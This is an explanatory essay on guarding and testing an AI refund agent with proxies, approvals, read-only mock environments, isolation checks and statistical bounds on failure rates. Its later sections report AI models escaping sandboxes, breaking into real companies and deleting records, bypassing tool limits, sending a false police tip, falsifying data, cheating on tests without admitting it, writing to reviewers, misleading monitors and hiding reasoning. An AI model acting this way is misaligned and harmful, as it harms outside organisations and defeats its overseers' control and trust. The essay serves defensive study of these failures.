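Anthropic routes tool calls in Claude Code and Cowork through proxies that enforce rules on files and networks. The proxies can also inspect what a tool returns before the model reads it. ConductorOne's *Splitting AI Agents to Contain Prompt Injection* describes a product in which agents approve or refuse employees' requests for access to company systems. The company started from the dual-model pattern, found that two levels were too few, and built several agents with different levels of clearance. This is the vendor's own account, which gives less assurance than an outside test would.

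### Asking a person

The `decide` step can send the action to an employee instead of applying a rule, and many agents began this way. Claude Code originally asked its users for approval before every write, shell command and network connection. Anthropic's usage data showed that users approved about 93% of these prompts and paid less attention to each one the more they received.

The number of bad requests people refuse is more useful than the approval rate, which can be high without carelessness if most requests deserved approval. The shop could measure these refusals by mixing a few refunds it knows to be wrong into an employee's queue, with payment disabled for those cases.

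People can give each prompt more attention when there are fewer of them. Claude Code's sandbox cut prompts by 84% because the operating system took over boundary checks that users had done by hand. Similarly, an employee who spends a minute on each of 200 refunds a day needs three hours and twenty minutes. If the rules settle all but the ten largest, the employee needs only ten minutes at that pace and has time to examine evidence such as the photograph of the kettle.

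The approver also has to see the real action. Errico cites research in which attackers forged approval prompts or made the displayed action differ from the one that ran. The approval screen should therefore show the frozen object and the facts from the database, not version 2's description of them. Approval then produces a permit for that object only.

Anthropic found that experienced Claude Code users let actions through automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupted the agent more often while it worked. Interrupting works for a long programming task, but not for a refund that takes effect in a second, unless the shop delays the payment.

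### Permitted actions that are wrong for the case

The rules still pass a £45 refund for an undamaged kettle, but the shop can limit how much such refunds cost.

The daily limit of £5,000 caps the total loss if the payments service counts refunds across all sessions, so that opening a new conversation does not reset the count. Making refunds reversible helps when somebody notices a mistake in time. If the shop approves refunds immediately but sends the money the next evening, an employee who finds thirty similar complaints in the morning can cancel all thirty refunds.

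Reviewing only refunds above a threshold catches large errors, but fraudsters can avoid review by keeping each refund below it. With a threshold of £75 and a limit of fifty refunds a day, fifty refunds of £74 would cost the shop £3,700 without an employee seeing any of them. If the shop also reviews a random tenth of the smaller refunds, the chance that all fifty escape review falls to 0.9^50, or about 0.5%.

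### Harmless actions that combine

An agent may have permission to read customer records and to email business partners. In Errico's example of a combined harm, the agent does one and then the other, sending personal data outside the company. A check that considers each call separately would allow both. *CaMeLoT* (2026) makes the same criticism of CaMeL, whose policies it calls "temporally local" because each inspects a single tool call. CaMeLoT adds *temporal logic*, a notation for rules about the order of events.

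A sequence rule for the shop could forbid email to outside addresses in any session that has read another customer's data. The rule should depend on whether version 2 read the data, because searching outgoing emails for copied text would miss a paraphrase. The rule would also block harmless emails later in the same session, so the shop might handle those emails in separate sessions.

Checking actions only within a single session can miss harmful combinations. Suppose version 2 may update a customer's postal address and may send a replacement kettle to the address on file. A fraudster could request the address change on Monday and the kettle on Tuesday, in separate sessions. To prevent this, the shop has to store the date of the change with the customer's record and refuse replacements for, say, a week afterwards.

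Nobody can list every dangerous sequence of tool calls. Twenty tools give 400 ordered pairs and 8,000 ordered triples, counting repeated use of the same tool. Rules about broad categories, such as "personal data" and "outside destination", cover many sequences at once, but they depend on someone labelling each tool and data source correctly.

### Gaps in the policy

Default-deny does not help when a rule omits a necessary condition. A rule that limits refunds to 100 without naming a currency will set the wrong limit for orders in other currencies. Policies also go out of date. O'Reilly's article describes a flaw in Salesforce's agent platform that researchers at the security company Noma disclosed in September 2025. The platform's list of trusted domains included one whose registration had expired. Customer data could be sent to that domain, which the researchers registered for about five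 dollars.

The policy takes more work to maintain as the number of tools grows. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, writes that he still hasn't fully figured out Amazon's permission system, and he is nervous about any design that asks ordinary users to think about policies. An operator can at least keep the policy in version control, assign each rule an owner and give every exception an expiry date.

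Saboo and Dong recommend automated tests that run whenever a prompt or a model changes. The printed gateway passes all four tests in their post, even though it would allow the $1,149 refund. Tests of a few chosen examples mostly cover cases the author has already thought of. Because the check is ordinary code, the shop can test it far more thoroughly than it can test version 2. For a £45 order, it could submit every amount from one penny to £1,000 and confirm that the check refuses everything above £45. This would take 100,000 calls to the check and none to a model.

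## Read-only mock environments

The shop can test its check without a model, but to learn which refunds version 2 would request, it has to let version 2 handle some complaints. The shop can do this in a *mock environment*, a stand-in for production where actions appear to work but change nothing real. There, version 2 can look up an order, refund it and email the customer without moving any of the shop's money.

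AWS's *AGENTSEC09-BP04 Establish scoped and controlled testing environments for agent security assessments* calls for an environment that resembles production closely enough to give valid findings, yet is separate enough that nothing an agent tries can reach real resources. These aims conflict because every real service the shop connects makes the test more realistic but also gives version 2 another way to do damage.

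### Building one for the refund candidate

The shop starts with a *snapshot*, a copy of its orders database at one moment. Before the copy enters the sandbox, a program replaces names, addresses, phone numbers and card details with invented ones. It has to do this consistently, so that a customer with three orders still has three under the invented name, and it has to leave totals and dates unchanged because the refund rules depend on them. Free text is harder to clean because no column label marks the personal data in it, such as a customer's remark that the kettle was a present for her sister at number 14. An employee can rewrite a few hundred messages for testing, but not the whole archive.

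Invented details can also turn out to be real. If the program makes up an email address at an ordinary-looking domain, somebody may already own that domain or register it later. The shop should use endings such as `.example` and `.invalid`, which internet standards reserve so that nobody can register them.

The shop then *mounts* the snapshot (connects it to the sandbox's file system) in read-only mode. Anthropic lets Cowork users choose between read-only, read-write and read-write-no-delete mounts. The no-delete mode suits an assistant that edits documents, but an agent can still destroy a file's contents by overwriting them. The snapshot needs the read-only mode, and the host should enforce it so that code in control of the guest can't turn it off.

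If Version 2 marks an order as refunded, it should find the refund when it looks again. A *writable layer* on top of the snapshot holds such changes. Each lookup checks the layer before the snapshot, each write goes only to the layer, and the shop deletes the layer when the run ends. The agent's long-term memory needs the same treatment. AWS warns that attack text from a test can otherwise enter the production agent's memory and affect real users.

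The mock environment also needs stand-ins for the payment and mail services. The payments stand-in accepts the same calls as the real service and replies in the same format, with a reference number. It should also refuse a second refund on the same order and sometimes time out, as the real service does. The mail stand-in stores each message and reports it as sent. Neither is connected to the service it imitates. The shop can use the same set-up to test an unfamiliar tool. Anthropic advises running such tools on fake data first, since the owner of a remote tool can change its behaviour after a customer has approved it.

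A *decoy credential* looks like a working key but gives access to nothing, and any attempt to use it raises an alarm. The shop might leave one in a settings file that version 2 has no reason to open. Both the stand-ins and the real payments service should recognise it. An alarm from a stand-in shows that version 2 tried a key it had found, while an alarm from the real service shows that the key got out of the sandbox. If each run has its own decoy, the alarm identifies the run. The absence of an alarm is only weak evidence of good behaviour, because version 2 may never have opened the file or may have recognised the decoy.

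The working credentials in the environment should be for testing only. AWS recommends replacing them after each round of tests, because they can end up in logs and written findings. It also recommends checking the access records for unexpected use.

Finally, a recorder outside the sandbox stores every call and every reply where version 2 cannot edit them.

### One refund call from start to finish

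Suppose the test uses order 2071, for a £45 kettle.

1. The test program takes the customer's complaint from the snapshot and passes it to version 2.
2. Version 2 looks up the order. The writable layer has no entry for it, so the total of £45 comes from the snapshot.
3. Version 2 requests a £45 refund, and the recorder stores the call.
4. A copy of the shop's enforcement point compares the request with the order and issues a permit that only the stand-in accepts.
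5. The payments stand-in replies "accepted" with a reference number, and the executor writes the refund to the layer.
6. Version 2 looks at the order again, finds the refund and emails the customer. The mail stand-in keeps the message.
7. The shop saves the recording and a list of the changes in the layer, then deletes the layer.

| Item | Changed? |
|---|---|
| Snapshot of orders | No |
| Writable layer | Yes, until the shop deleted it |
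| Records of the two stand-ins | Yes, until the shop resets them |
| Recording | Yes, and the shop keeps it |
| Bill for running the model | Yes, by a small amount |
| Real orders database | Not by version 2 |
| Shop's bank account | Not by the refund |
| Customer's inbox | No |

The recording and the bill are real changes, so the shop has to define "production" before it can claim that production is unaffected. Here, production includes the orders database, the payments account and everything a customer can see.

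### The noninterference property

The environment should guarantee that production ends in the state it would have reached if the candidate had never run, whatever sequence of actions the candidate takes.

To write this as a formula, let *s* be production's state at the start. Let *w* be a sequence of events, some caused by version 2 and others by customers, employees and other programs. Let purge(*w*) be the same sequence without version 2's events, and let run(*s*, *w*) be production's state after the sequence. The property is

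run(*s*, *w*) = run(*s*, purge(*w*)) for every *s* and every *w*

Suppose one customer orders a toaster, version 2 refunds a kettle, and another customer cancels an order. Purging removes the refund and leaves the toaster order and the cancellation. If the property holds, the full and purged sequences both leave production with one new order, one cancellation and no refund.

Goguen and Meseguer introduced this kind of requirement in *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982) and called it *noninterference*. One group of users does not interfere with another if the first group's actions have no effect on what the second group can see. Their definition compares what users see, but the shop's version compares the whole state of production, so it also covers a changed record that nobody has looked at yet.

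The shop only has to examine each route out of the sandbox, such as a mount, a tool or a network connection, and show that it ends at a stand-in or a read-only copy. It does not have to examine every possible sequence of events. Suppose that no single action by version 2 can change production, whatever state production is in, and that production handles all other events using only its own state. Then removing version 2's actions from a sequence one by one never changes the result.

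Like Anderson's attack exercises, tests can disprove the property but can't prove it. The shop can test it by replaying the same customer events on two identical copies of production, running version 2 alongside only one of them, and comparing the results. This is better than comparing the real database before and after a run, because customers keep placing orders that also change the database.

The formula leaves out time and treats everyone else's behaviour as fixed. If version 2 slows the website and a customer gives up on buying a toaster, the formula doesn't include the lost order, even though version 2 caused it. If an employee reads the recording of a test and changes a real order because of it, the formula leaves that out too.

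### What read-only access does not prevent

Noninterference applies in a particular direction. The shop uses it to keep version 2 from affecting production, which protects *integrity*, but the snapshot deliberately passes information from production to version 2. A read-only account on the customer database can still copy every row. To protect secrecy, the shop has to rely on replacing personal data and limiting outgoing traffic.

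Some reads also have effects. A program that reads an order may lock it, as the shop's own check does, and other programs must wait. A query that searches ten million rows can slow the checkout. Some cloud databases charge by the amount of data read. At £5 per terabyte, a query that reads two terabytes costs £10, and an agent that repeats it 200 times spends £2,000. The snapshot keeps locks and load away from production, but the shop still needs a limit on query charges.

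Web requests are harder to classify as read-only. Under web standards, fetching a page should not change anything important on the server, but sites don't have to comply. For example, a program may cancel an order just by opening a link in an email.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes models that used link-shortening services to get around limits in a tool for fetching web pages. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, these were length limits that Anthropic had set to block unwanted actions such as injection attacks. Creating a short link adds a record to another company's server, so the models could cause writes through a tool meant only for reading.

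A read can also be wrong even if it changes nothing. Search Engine Journal reports that Claude Mythos 5, while a researcher was using it internally, queried a state agency's database without paying the usual fee. It used an access token that the agency's public dashboard gives to every visitor. A rule that blocks only writes would have allowed this.

### Why the recording is also untrusted

The recording carries version 2's output out of the sandbox to graders, employees and training programs. Each may act on that output, so each has to treat it as untrusted input.

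Anthropic has found that a model's reasoning can mislead an automated reviewer. In September 2026 it tested new monitors, which read a model's chain of thought after a run has ended, on transcripts from the incidents described below. The monitors caught all but the incident that most worried Anthropic. They would have missed that one because the model's reasoning led them to judge that its environment was simulated and that nobody was being harmed.

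Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that a model in training began leaving notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks that had never mentioned a reviewer. Anthropic discarded three days of training and changed the tasks that the model had learned this from. Anthropic's staff also sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms.

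The shop should therefore grade version 2 mainly on what the stand-ins and the writable layer recorded, as it does with reports of finished work. An employee still needs to read the emails to judge their tone, so the shop should display them as plain text to keep any script in a message from running in the employee's browser.

Training needs stricter rules, because the next model can learn whatever is in the recording. A customer's injected instruction could enter the training data along with version 2's reply. Anthropic also found that some of its training runs had accidentally used the model's chain of thought, which it tries to avoid because this may teach a model to hide its reasoning. If the recorder stores messages, reasoning, calls and replies in separate fields, the shop can choose which fields to pass on for training.

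### Six kinds of mock environment

The simplest stand-in is a *fixed stub*, which gives the same reply to every call. A developer can write one in an afternoon, but a stub that accepts refunds will accept ten for the same purchase.

*Record-and-replay* saves replies from the real service and returns them when the same requests recur. The replies are authentic, but the recording has none for a new request from version 2. If version 2 has a 90% chance of making the same call as version 1 at each step, only 53% of six-step runs stay within the recording, and those runs show the least about how the two versions differ.

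A *stateful simulator* keeps its own record of transactions, so it can reject a duplicate refund. Somebody has to program every rule of the real service and update the simulator whenever that service changes. This is practical for the payments service, which has few rules, but not for an entire office suite.

Developers can have a language model generate a mock environment's replies instead of writing them by hand. Ruan, Dong and colleagues introduced this method in *Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox* (2023), with a system called ToolEmu. ToolEmu gives GPT-4 a description of a tool and the agent's call, and GPT-4 writes what the tool might have returned. ToolEmu can also steer the scenario towards conditions in which the agent is likely to fail. Another language model then scores the run. The test set contains 36 high-stakes tools and 144 test cases. Human reviewers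 judged that 68.8% of the failures ToolEmu found would be real failures outside the emulator. Even the safest agent tested failed in 23.9% of cases, according to the automated scorer.

Imitated tools also allow experiments that would be reckless with working ones. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed training environments that rewarded cheating, then tested it with another language model simulating every tool. The model broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated companies. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's released models did not misbehave as much. For the refund test, the main weakness of imitated tools is inconsistency, since a language model may give an order total as £45 in one reply and £54 in the next. Version 2's text could also steer the model that imitates the tools, but if that model has no tools of its own, the worst result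 is a misleading reply.

A *copy-on-write clone* reproduces the real software and data, but it shares the original's stored data and saves only the parts that change. If the database takes up 200 GB and each run changes 1% of it, fifty clones of one snapshot need 100 GB on top of the snapshot, compared with 10,000 GB for fifty full copies. A faithful clone also includes production's settings. If these include the real mail server's address and the data includes a queue of unsent emails, the clone may send them all when it starts. The shop has to remove keys, scheduled jobs and outside addresses before it starts the clone.

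In a *shadow run*, the candidate receives real requests, but the runtime records its actions instead of executing them. Version 1 deals with the customer, and version 2, the candidate, gets a copy of the message. No other method gives version 2 such realistic requests, but the run becomes less realistic after version 2's first action. The shop never pays version 2's refund, so the reply to that action has to be made up. Version 2 also needs to see the order as it stood when the message arrived. Otherwise, if version 1 refunds the kettle before version 2 looks up the order, version 2 will find that the shop has already paid.

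| Kind | Realism | Cost | What could still reach production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed stub | Low | A few hours' work | A call that bypasses the stub |
| Record-and-replay | High until the candidate departs from the recording | Low, plus new recordings when the service changes | A request with no saved reply, if the tool forwards it to the real service |
| Stateful simulator | Good for the rules its developers included | Weeks of work and regular updates | A function the simulator lacks, if the set-up falls back on the real one |
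| Tools imitated by a language model | Plausible but sometimes inconsistent | Little preparation, but one model call per reply | Nothing, if the imitating model has no tools |
| Copy-on-write clone | Very high for software and data | Some storage, plus the removal of production settings | Copied keys, scheduled jobs and addresses |
| Shadow run | Highest for requests, lower after the first action | A second model run for each request, and access to real personal data | Live reads, and any action the runtime fails to hold back |

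The shop can combine these methods. It might test version 2 on a clone of the orders database with a payment simulator, and start shadow runs once those tests go well.

### Tests that reached real organisations

In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own cyber security tests for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 runs, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The tests asked the models to break into fictional companies and find a hidden piece of text. According to the prompt, the environment was a simulation with no internet access, but it did have access, so the models, unlike OpenAI's agents, did not have to break out of the test environment.

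In one test, the fictional company had the same name as a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 got into the real company's systems in four runs, reached a database with several hundred rows of production data, and deleted records. In another, Mythos 5 published a harmful software package in a public registry. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. In a third, an internal research model that could not reach its fictional target scanned about 9,000 addresses and broke into one company's application. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed anything.

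Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, that its search had missed. It then broadened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an automated scan flagged, and Anthropic found no other case as serious.

The tests came from Irregular, which evaluates models for AI developers. Two other developers had similar incidents in Irregular's tests. Meta's Muse Spark broke into one company's systems, according to Gold's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026), and Google's Gemini broke into three companies' systems, according to Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026).

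Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says its engineers normally check that an invented name does not belong to anyone, but they missed this domain because it was not widely known. A person familiar with the matter told Sabin that Irregular and the AI developers had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, so each side had its own idea of how the tests would run. Anthropic likewise blames a misunderstanding between the two companies. Both assumed, without testing, that the environment matched its description.

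### Why the prompt cannot provide the isolation

The prompt's false statement that there was no internet access may have made matters worse. Anthropic wrote in July that this statement was why Claude mistook real systems for parts of the exercise, but in September it withdrew that explanation as too strong. Its researchers had rerun the models from partway through the incidents with altered evidence. When they made it clearer that the environment was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often when the researchers added signs that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model had stopped by itself when it recognised a real target, but it continued in most reruns.

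Better prompts therefore help with some models. Anthropic now asks evaluators to list what is in and out of scope, and to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims ("You do not have internet access"). If the set-up is wrong, an instruction still applies, but a claim may be false and give the model a reason to dismiss what it finds.

Instructions also fail in ordinary tasks. Search Engine Journal describes a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 was supposed to stop before the final step of a web form. It submitted the form several times because it expected one more confirmation page. In another case, the same model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide while working on example tasks. Its instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information but did not mention forms. The police system marked the tip as spam, and Anthropic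 discovered it more than two months later.

In a third case, an unreleased research model was given a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, or the model closed it by accident, the model submitted the real form. The designers had supplied a mock without removing access to the original. Anthropic has since cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Similarly, if the shop's payments stand-in crashes, the run should stop, and version 2 should have no route to the real payments service.

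### Verifying isolation before each run

Anthropic believes that its four incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. It had relied largely on one layer, the configuration, and now asks partners to verify that configuration before every evaluation. The shop should do this from outside the sandbox, where neither version 2 nor a mistake in the sandbox can affect the result:

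1. A small test program inside the sandbox tries to reach a server that the shop owns on the internet. It tries a direct connection, a name lookup and every supporting service.
2. A program outside reads that server's log and confirms that nothing arrived. It also sends the same requests from an ordinary computer and confirms that those do arrive, since a broken server would record nothing in either case.
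3. The outside program compares the firewall rules and mounts with the approved versions, and confirms that the addresses for payments and mail lead to the stand-ins.
4. It presents the run's test credential to the real payments service, which should refuse it.
5. If any check fails, version 2 does not start.

The outside program should repeat its checks throughout a long test and stop the run if one fails, because somebody could change a network rule after the first check. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents, for example, took between about 10 and 34 hours of active work. Anthropic has also built a classifier that blocks a tool call when a model tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access, then ends the task and alerts a person.

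Reviewing transcripts afterwards is a poor substitute for a read-only mock environment. With six bad runs in 141,006, a reviewer who reads 1,000 transcripts at random has about a 4% chance of seeing a bad one. Irregular says its tests are full of simulated attacks, so monitoring tools also flag legitimate behaviour.

The checks should add little time to testing. If they take 30 seconds and the operator prepares 50 sandboxes at a time, 2,000 runs need only 20 extra minutes, and Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations. A more serious objection than speed is that some tests need the internet, although tests of a refund candidate do not. Irregular argues that a cyber test without internet access can be less realistic, because attackers use the internet. For tests that need it, Anthropic plans to work out with each evaluator whether they can reliably detect and stop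 a run that leaves its scope.

The checks can find only the routes they test. They would have caught the open connections in Irregular's tests, but not the unknown flaws that OpenAI's agents used. To look for such flaws, Anthropic recommends having the model under test examine the sandbox's configuration and then try to escape. It recommends doing this under close supervision and without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox. It also wants evaluators to confirm beforehand that each task has a solution, because impossible tasks can cause trouble.

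Names need checking again before each run. Irregular points out that people register new domains all the time, so a company that was fictional when the engineers wrote the test may be real by the time a model takes it.

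## What a clean run in a mock environment shows

Suppose version 2 handles 300 complaints in the mock environment, and the recording contains no wrong refund, no call outside the task and no use of a decoy key. The shop would know even without the recording that version 2 did no harm during the test, because the stand-ins and the read-only snapshot kept every action away from production. But it has to infer from the 300 runs whether version 2 will do harm once it handles real refunds, much as a factory infers the quality of a shipment from the few items it inspects.

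### The zero-failure bound

If version 2 fails on a random complaint with probability *p*, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is again (1 − *p*)^*n*, provided that the runs are independent. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For large *n*, this limit is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 300 clean runs, the limit is 0.99%. The true failure rate may be zero, but the test cannot rule out a rate of nearly one in a hundred tasks.

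| Clean runs | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate, with 10,000 tasks a day | Time for the shop to receive that many complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 950 | A few hours |
| 300 | 0.99% | About 100 | A day and a half |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 10 | 15 days |
| 30,000 | 0.010% | 1 | 5 months |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1 every ten days | 4 years |

Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 therefore takes about 300,000 runs, more than the number of complaints the shop receives in four years. Larger companies face the same limit at lower failure rates. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes tests on hundreds of thousands of conversations and warns that they cannot be expected to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance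 of appearing in a sample of a million.

Retesting can easily invalidate the limit. A candidate that fails 1% of the time still passes a 300-run test about 5% of the time. If the shop tries twenty equally bad versions of the prompt, on average one will pass. The shop should count every attempt, or hold back a set of complaints for one final test.

The formula also holds only if the reviewer notices every failure. If the reviewer notices a fraction *s* of them, the limit rises to about 3/(*s* × *n*). If the shop's reviewer missed about 17% of failures, the rate at which Claude Code's classifier misses overeager actions, the shop's limit would rise from 0.99% to 1.2%. Some failures are harder to notice because the result looks right. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that five models broke the rules of AISI's cyber security tests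 in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs. AISI adds that models did not reliably admit this when asked. A reviewer who checked only whether the model had solved the task could have counted those runs as clean.

### Repeated cases and chosen cases

The shop's 300 runs may amount to far fewer than 300 independent tests. If an employee wrote 30 complaints, the shop ran each one ten times, and version 2 always treats the same complaint the same way, the shop has 30 independent results and the limit is 9.5%. Language models vary somewhat from run to run, so the actual limit would lie between 0.99% and 9.5%. Complaints that a program generated from a single template cause the same problem, which is harder to see because no two complaints are identical.

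An adversary also weakens the bound, because it describes an average over complaints like those in the test, and a fraudster doesn't send average complaints. Suppose one wording in 100,000 gets version 2 to pay for undamaged goods. A random sample of 300 has a 0.3% chance of containing it, but a customer who finds it can use it every time. Testing more random complaints would help very little. The shop needs people or programs that search for such wordings, and the refund limits for the ones they miss.

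Even without an adversary, a small change in the task can matter more than a large number of runs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test by Apollo Research, which examines models for deception. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. It falsified none in 20,000 further runs where the prompt included an explanation of the harm false labels would do. By the formula, those clean runs exclude any rate above 0.015% for prompts with the explanation. The measured rate without the explanation was 0.17%, about eleven times that limit. A tester who made only 300 runs without the explanation would have had a 60% chance of seeing no falsified labels.

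### Where the mock differs from the shop

The bound covers only work that resembles the test, and every mock environment leaves something out.

A clean run doesn't show how a model would handle cases missing from the mock environment. If the program that builds the snapshot drops every order with a gift card, version 2 never has to decide how to refund one. Such gaps can also make a model look more dangerous than it would be elsewhere. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a simulated company network that two OpenAI models broke into in every completed run. The network had no real users, none of the old systems that accumulate in a real company, and no staff responding to attacks. A set-up error also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

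A snapshot of the shop's June orders contains no Christmas returns, so a clean run on it doesn't show how the model would handle them. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) found that the rate of a given misbehaviour in ChatGPT often varied more while one model was in service than between that model and the next. Part of this variation may come from changes OpenAI made to the system prompt during that time. Still, the shop would benefit from taking a fresh snapshot shortly before the final test.

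Stubs in a mock environment may never fail, whereas real services time out and return errors. Williams and colleagues note that unexpected tool failures often lead models to misbehave. If a payments stub always replies "accepted", the run can't show whether version 2 would respond to an error by retrying a refund it has already made or by looking for another route.

**Consequences don't build up.** The shop deletes the writable layer after each run, so version 2 is never tested on the results of its earlier decisions. In production, customers who hear that the shop refunds kettles without question will send more complaints about kettles.

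Short runs can also miss problems that appear only when a model works for a long time. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work on one task for very long periods. OpenAI had told it to post its results only in the company's Slack, but the benchmark's instructions asked for a public post. The model spent an hour finding a way past its sandbox and then posted publicly. Earlier models had given up, so a test of the usual length might well have been clean. OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs. If version 2 will handle a whole day's queue in one session, testing it on single complaints won't show how it behaves over a session that long.

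### Simulated rates compared with real ones

OpenAI has measured some of the effect of these gaps on its own models. Williams and colleagues took users' conversations with an older ChatGPT model, removed the last reply and had a candidate model write a new one. They graded the new replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use. After OpenAI released the candidate, they applied the same graders to its real conversations. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their predictions before looking at the real rates.

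The simulation's typical prediction was off by a factor of 1.5. Among misbehaviours whose real rate changed by at least that factor, it got the direction right in 12 of 13 comparable cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual test, a set of deliberately difficult prompts. But overall, the simulation was no more accurate than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor. That assumption gave an equal or better prediction for 9 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour.

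The simulation's largest error was in predicting how often the model would use the browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a search. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Because the model and the conversations now matched real use, any remaining difference from the real rates had to come from the test environment. The environment accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst prediction would have been off by a factor of about 2.5.

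Those were mostly chats. An agent is harder to simulate because its tool calls depend on files and services that keep changing. Williams and colleagues took about 120,000 sessions between OpenAI employees and Codex, the company's programming agent, and used a language model to imitate the tools. They then showed a judge model a real ending and a simulated one and asked which was real. The judge chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the imitating model could also consult the original session, a copy of the code from that date, past tool replies and read-only network services. Replaying GPT-5.4's sessions with GPT-5.4 also gave misbehaviour rates close to the real ones.

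This is encouraging, but the researchers had spent eight rounds improving the simulator against that kind of judge, and a stronger judge might do better. They also compared how often agents misbehave, not how often they complete their tasks, so the results don't show whether an agent that completes 90% of refunds in a mock would complete as many in production.

### Evaluation awareness

A perfect copy of the shop's data would still mislead if version 2 behaved differently in tests. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is in a test. Williams and colleagues measured it for GPT-5.2 in three ways:

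| Measure | Real conversations | Replayed conversations | Alignment tests | Capability tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of the model, when asked, calls the session a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 99.99–100% | 98.89–100% |
| The reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% | 0% |
| The reasoning considers how someone will grade or monitor the work | 0.12% | 0.076% | 62–76% | 0.8–29% |

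The top row measures what the model can recognise when asked, and the other two rows measure what it mentions unprompted. The separate copy seems to have relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called `solution.py`.

Later models more often remark in their reasoning that they are being evaluated. In Apollo's tests, 41.1% of Astra's runs contained such a remark, compared with 27.7% of GPT-5.5's at the same setting. At Astra's highest setting, the share was 50.6%. Apollo, which had three days for testing, concluded that low rates of misbehaviour under these conditions are not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

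The effect of this awareness on behaviour is less clear. The Decoder's *Blackmail becomes go-to strategy for AI models facing shutdown* reports that in Anthropic's 2025 tests of 16 models in simulated companies, the models chose harmful actions more often when they believed the situation was real. This fits the worry that models behave better when they think they are being tested. But the models formed that belief themselves, so whatever led a model to think the situation was real may also have affected what it did.

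A model that suspects it is being tested can also act more carelessly. In the incidents at Anthropic, models attacked real companies after mistaking them for part of an exercise. The shop therefore can't correct for this suspicion by adding a safety margin, because it doesn't know whether the suspicion made the model look safer or more dangerous than it is.

OpenAI tried to remove the effect of test awareness from a comparison of Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on replayed Codex tasks. Astra showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the tasks and Sol in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original sessions, which came from a mixture of models. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had mentioned a test, Astra still received 57% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. Remarks about testing therefore do not explain Astra's better result, but unspoken awareness might. OpenAI reports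 that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than Sol and is less likely to put incriminating information there.

### Making the test harder to recognise

The shop's precautions can reveal to version 2 that it is being tested. No real customer has an address that ends in `.example` or `.invalid`, and version 2 may well have learned what these endings are for. The shop could buy a few ordinary-looking domains and use those for its invented customers. It would then have to keep renewing them, because somebody else could buy a lapsed domain and own its addresses.

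Replaying past sessions avoids many of these signs, since real customers wrote the messages. It works best for comparing versions. If the shop gives the same past complaints to versions 1 and 2 in the same mock environment, faults in the environment affect both, and the difference between their rates is more reliable than either rate alone. OpenAI compared Astra and Sol this way with 54,218 Codex tasks. Astra received 34 flags for actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, and Sol received 73. If the flags are independent, a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. However, the simulated endings were somewhat less convincing than in the earlier work, and the judge mistook them for the real ones 42.6% of the time.

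Neither model received a flag at the next level, which covers actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. By the zero-failure bound, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 18,000 after 54,218 clean tasks.

A company can also replay sessions to test its safeguards. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that it had paused internal access to its long-running model after finding failures that its earlier evaluations had missed. It added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging single actions, then replayed a small set of the sessions in which the model had misbehaved with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low severity. It restored limited access and saw no serious circumvention in the several weeks before it published the report.

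OpenAI gives no counts for this replay, and the set was small, so it would support only a loose bound. The model also did not always repeat its earlier misbehaviour, partly because OpenAI could not reconstruct the environments exactly, so a session without an alarm may have contained nothing to catch. The replay does show that the new monitor could catch failures of a kind OpenAI had already seen.

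Shadow runs avoid the problem of old requests and steadily supply new cases, but only the start of each run is fully realistic.

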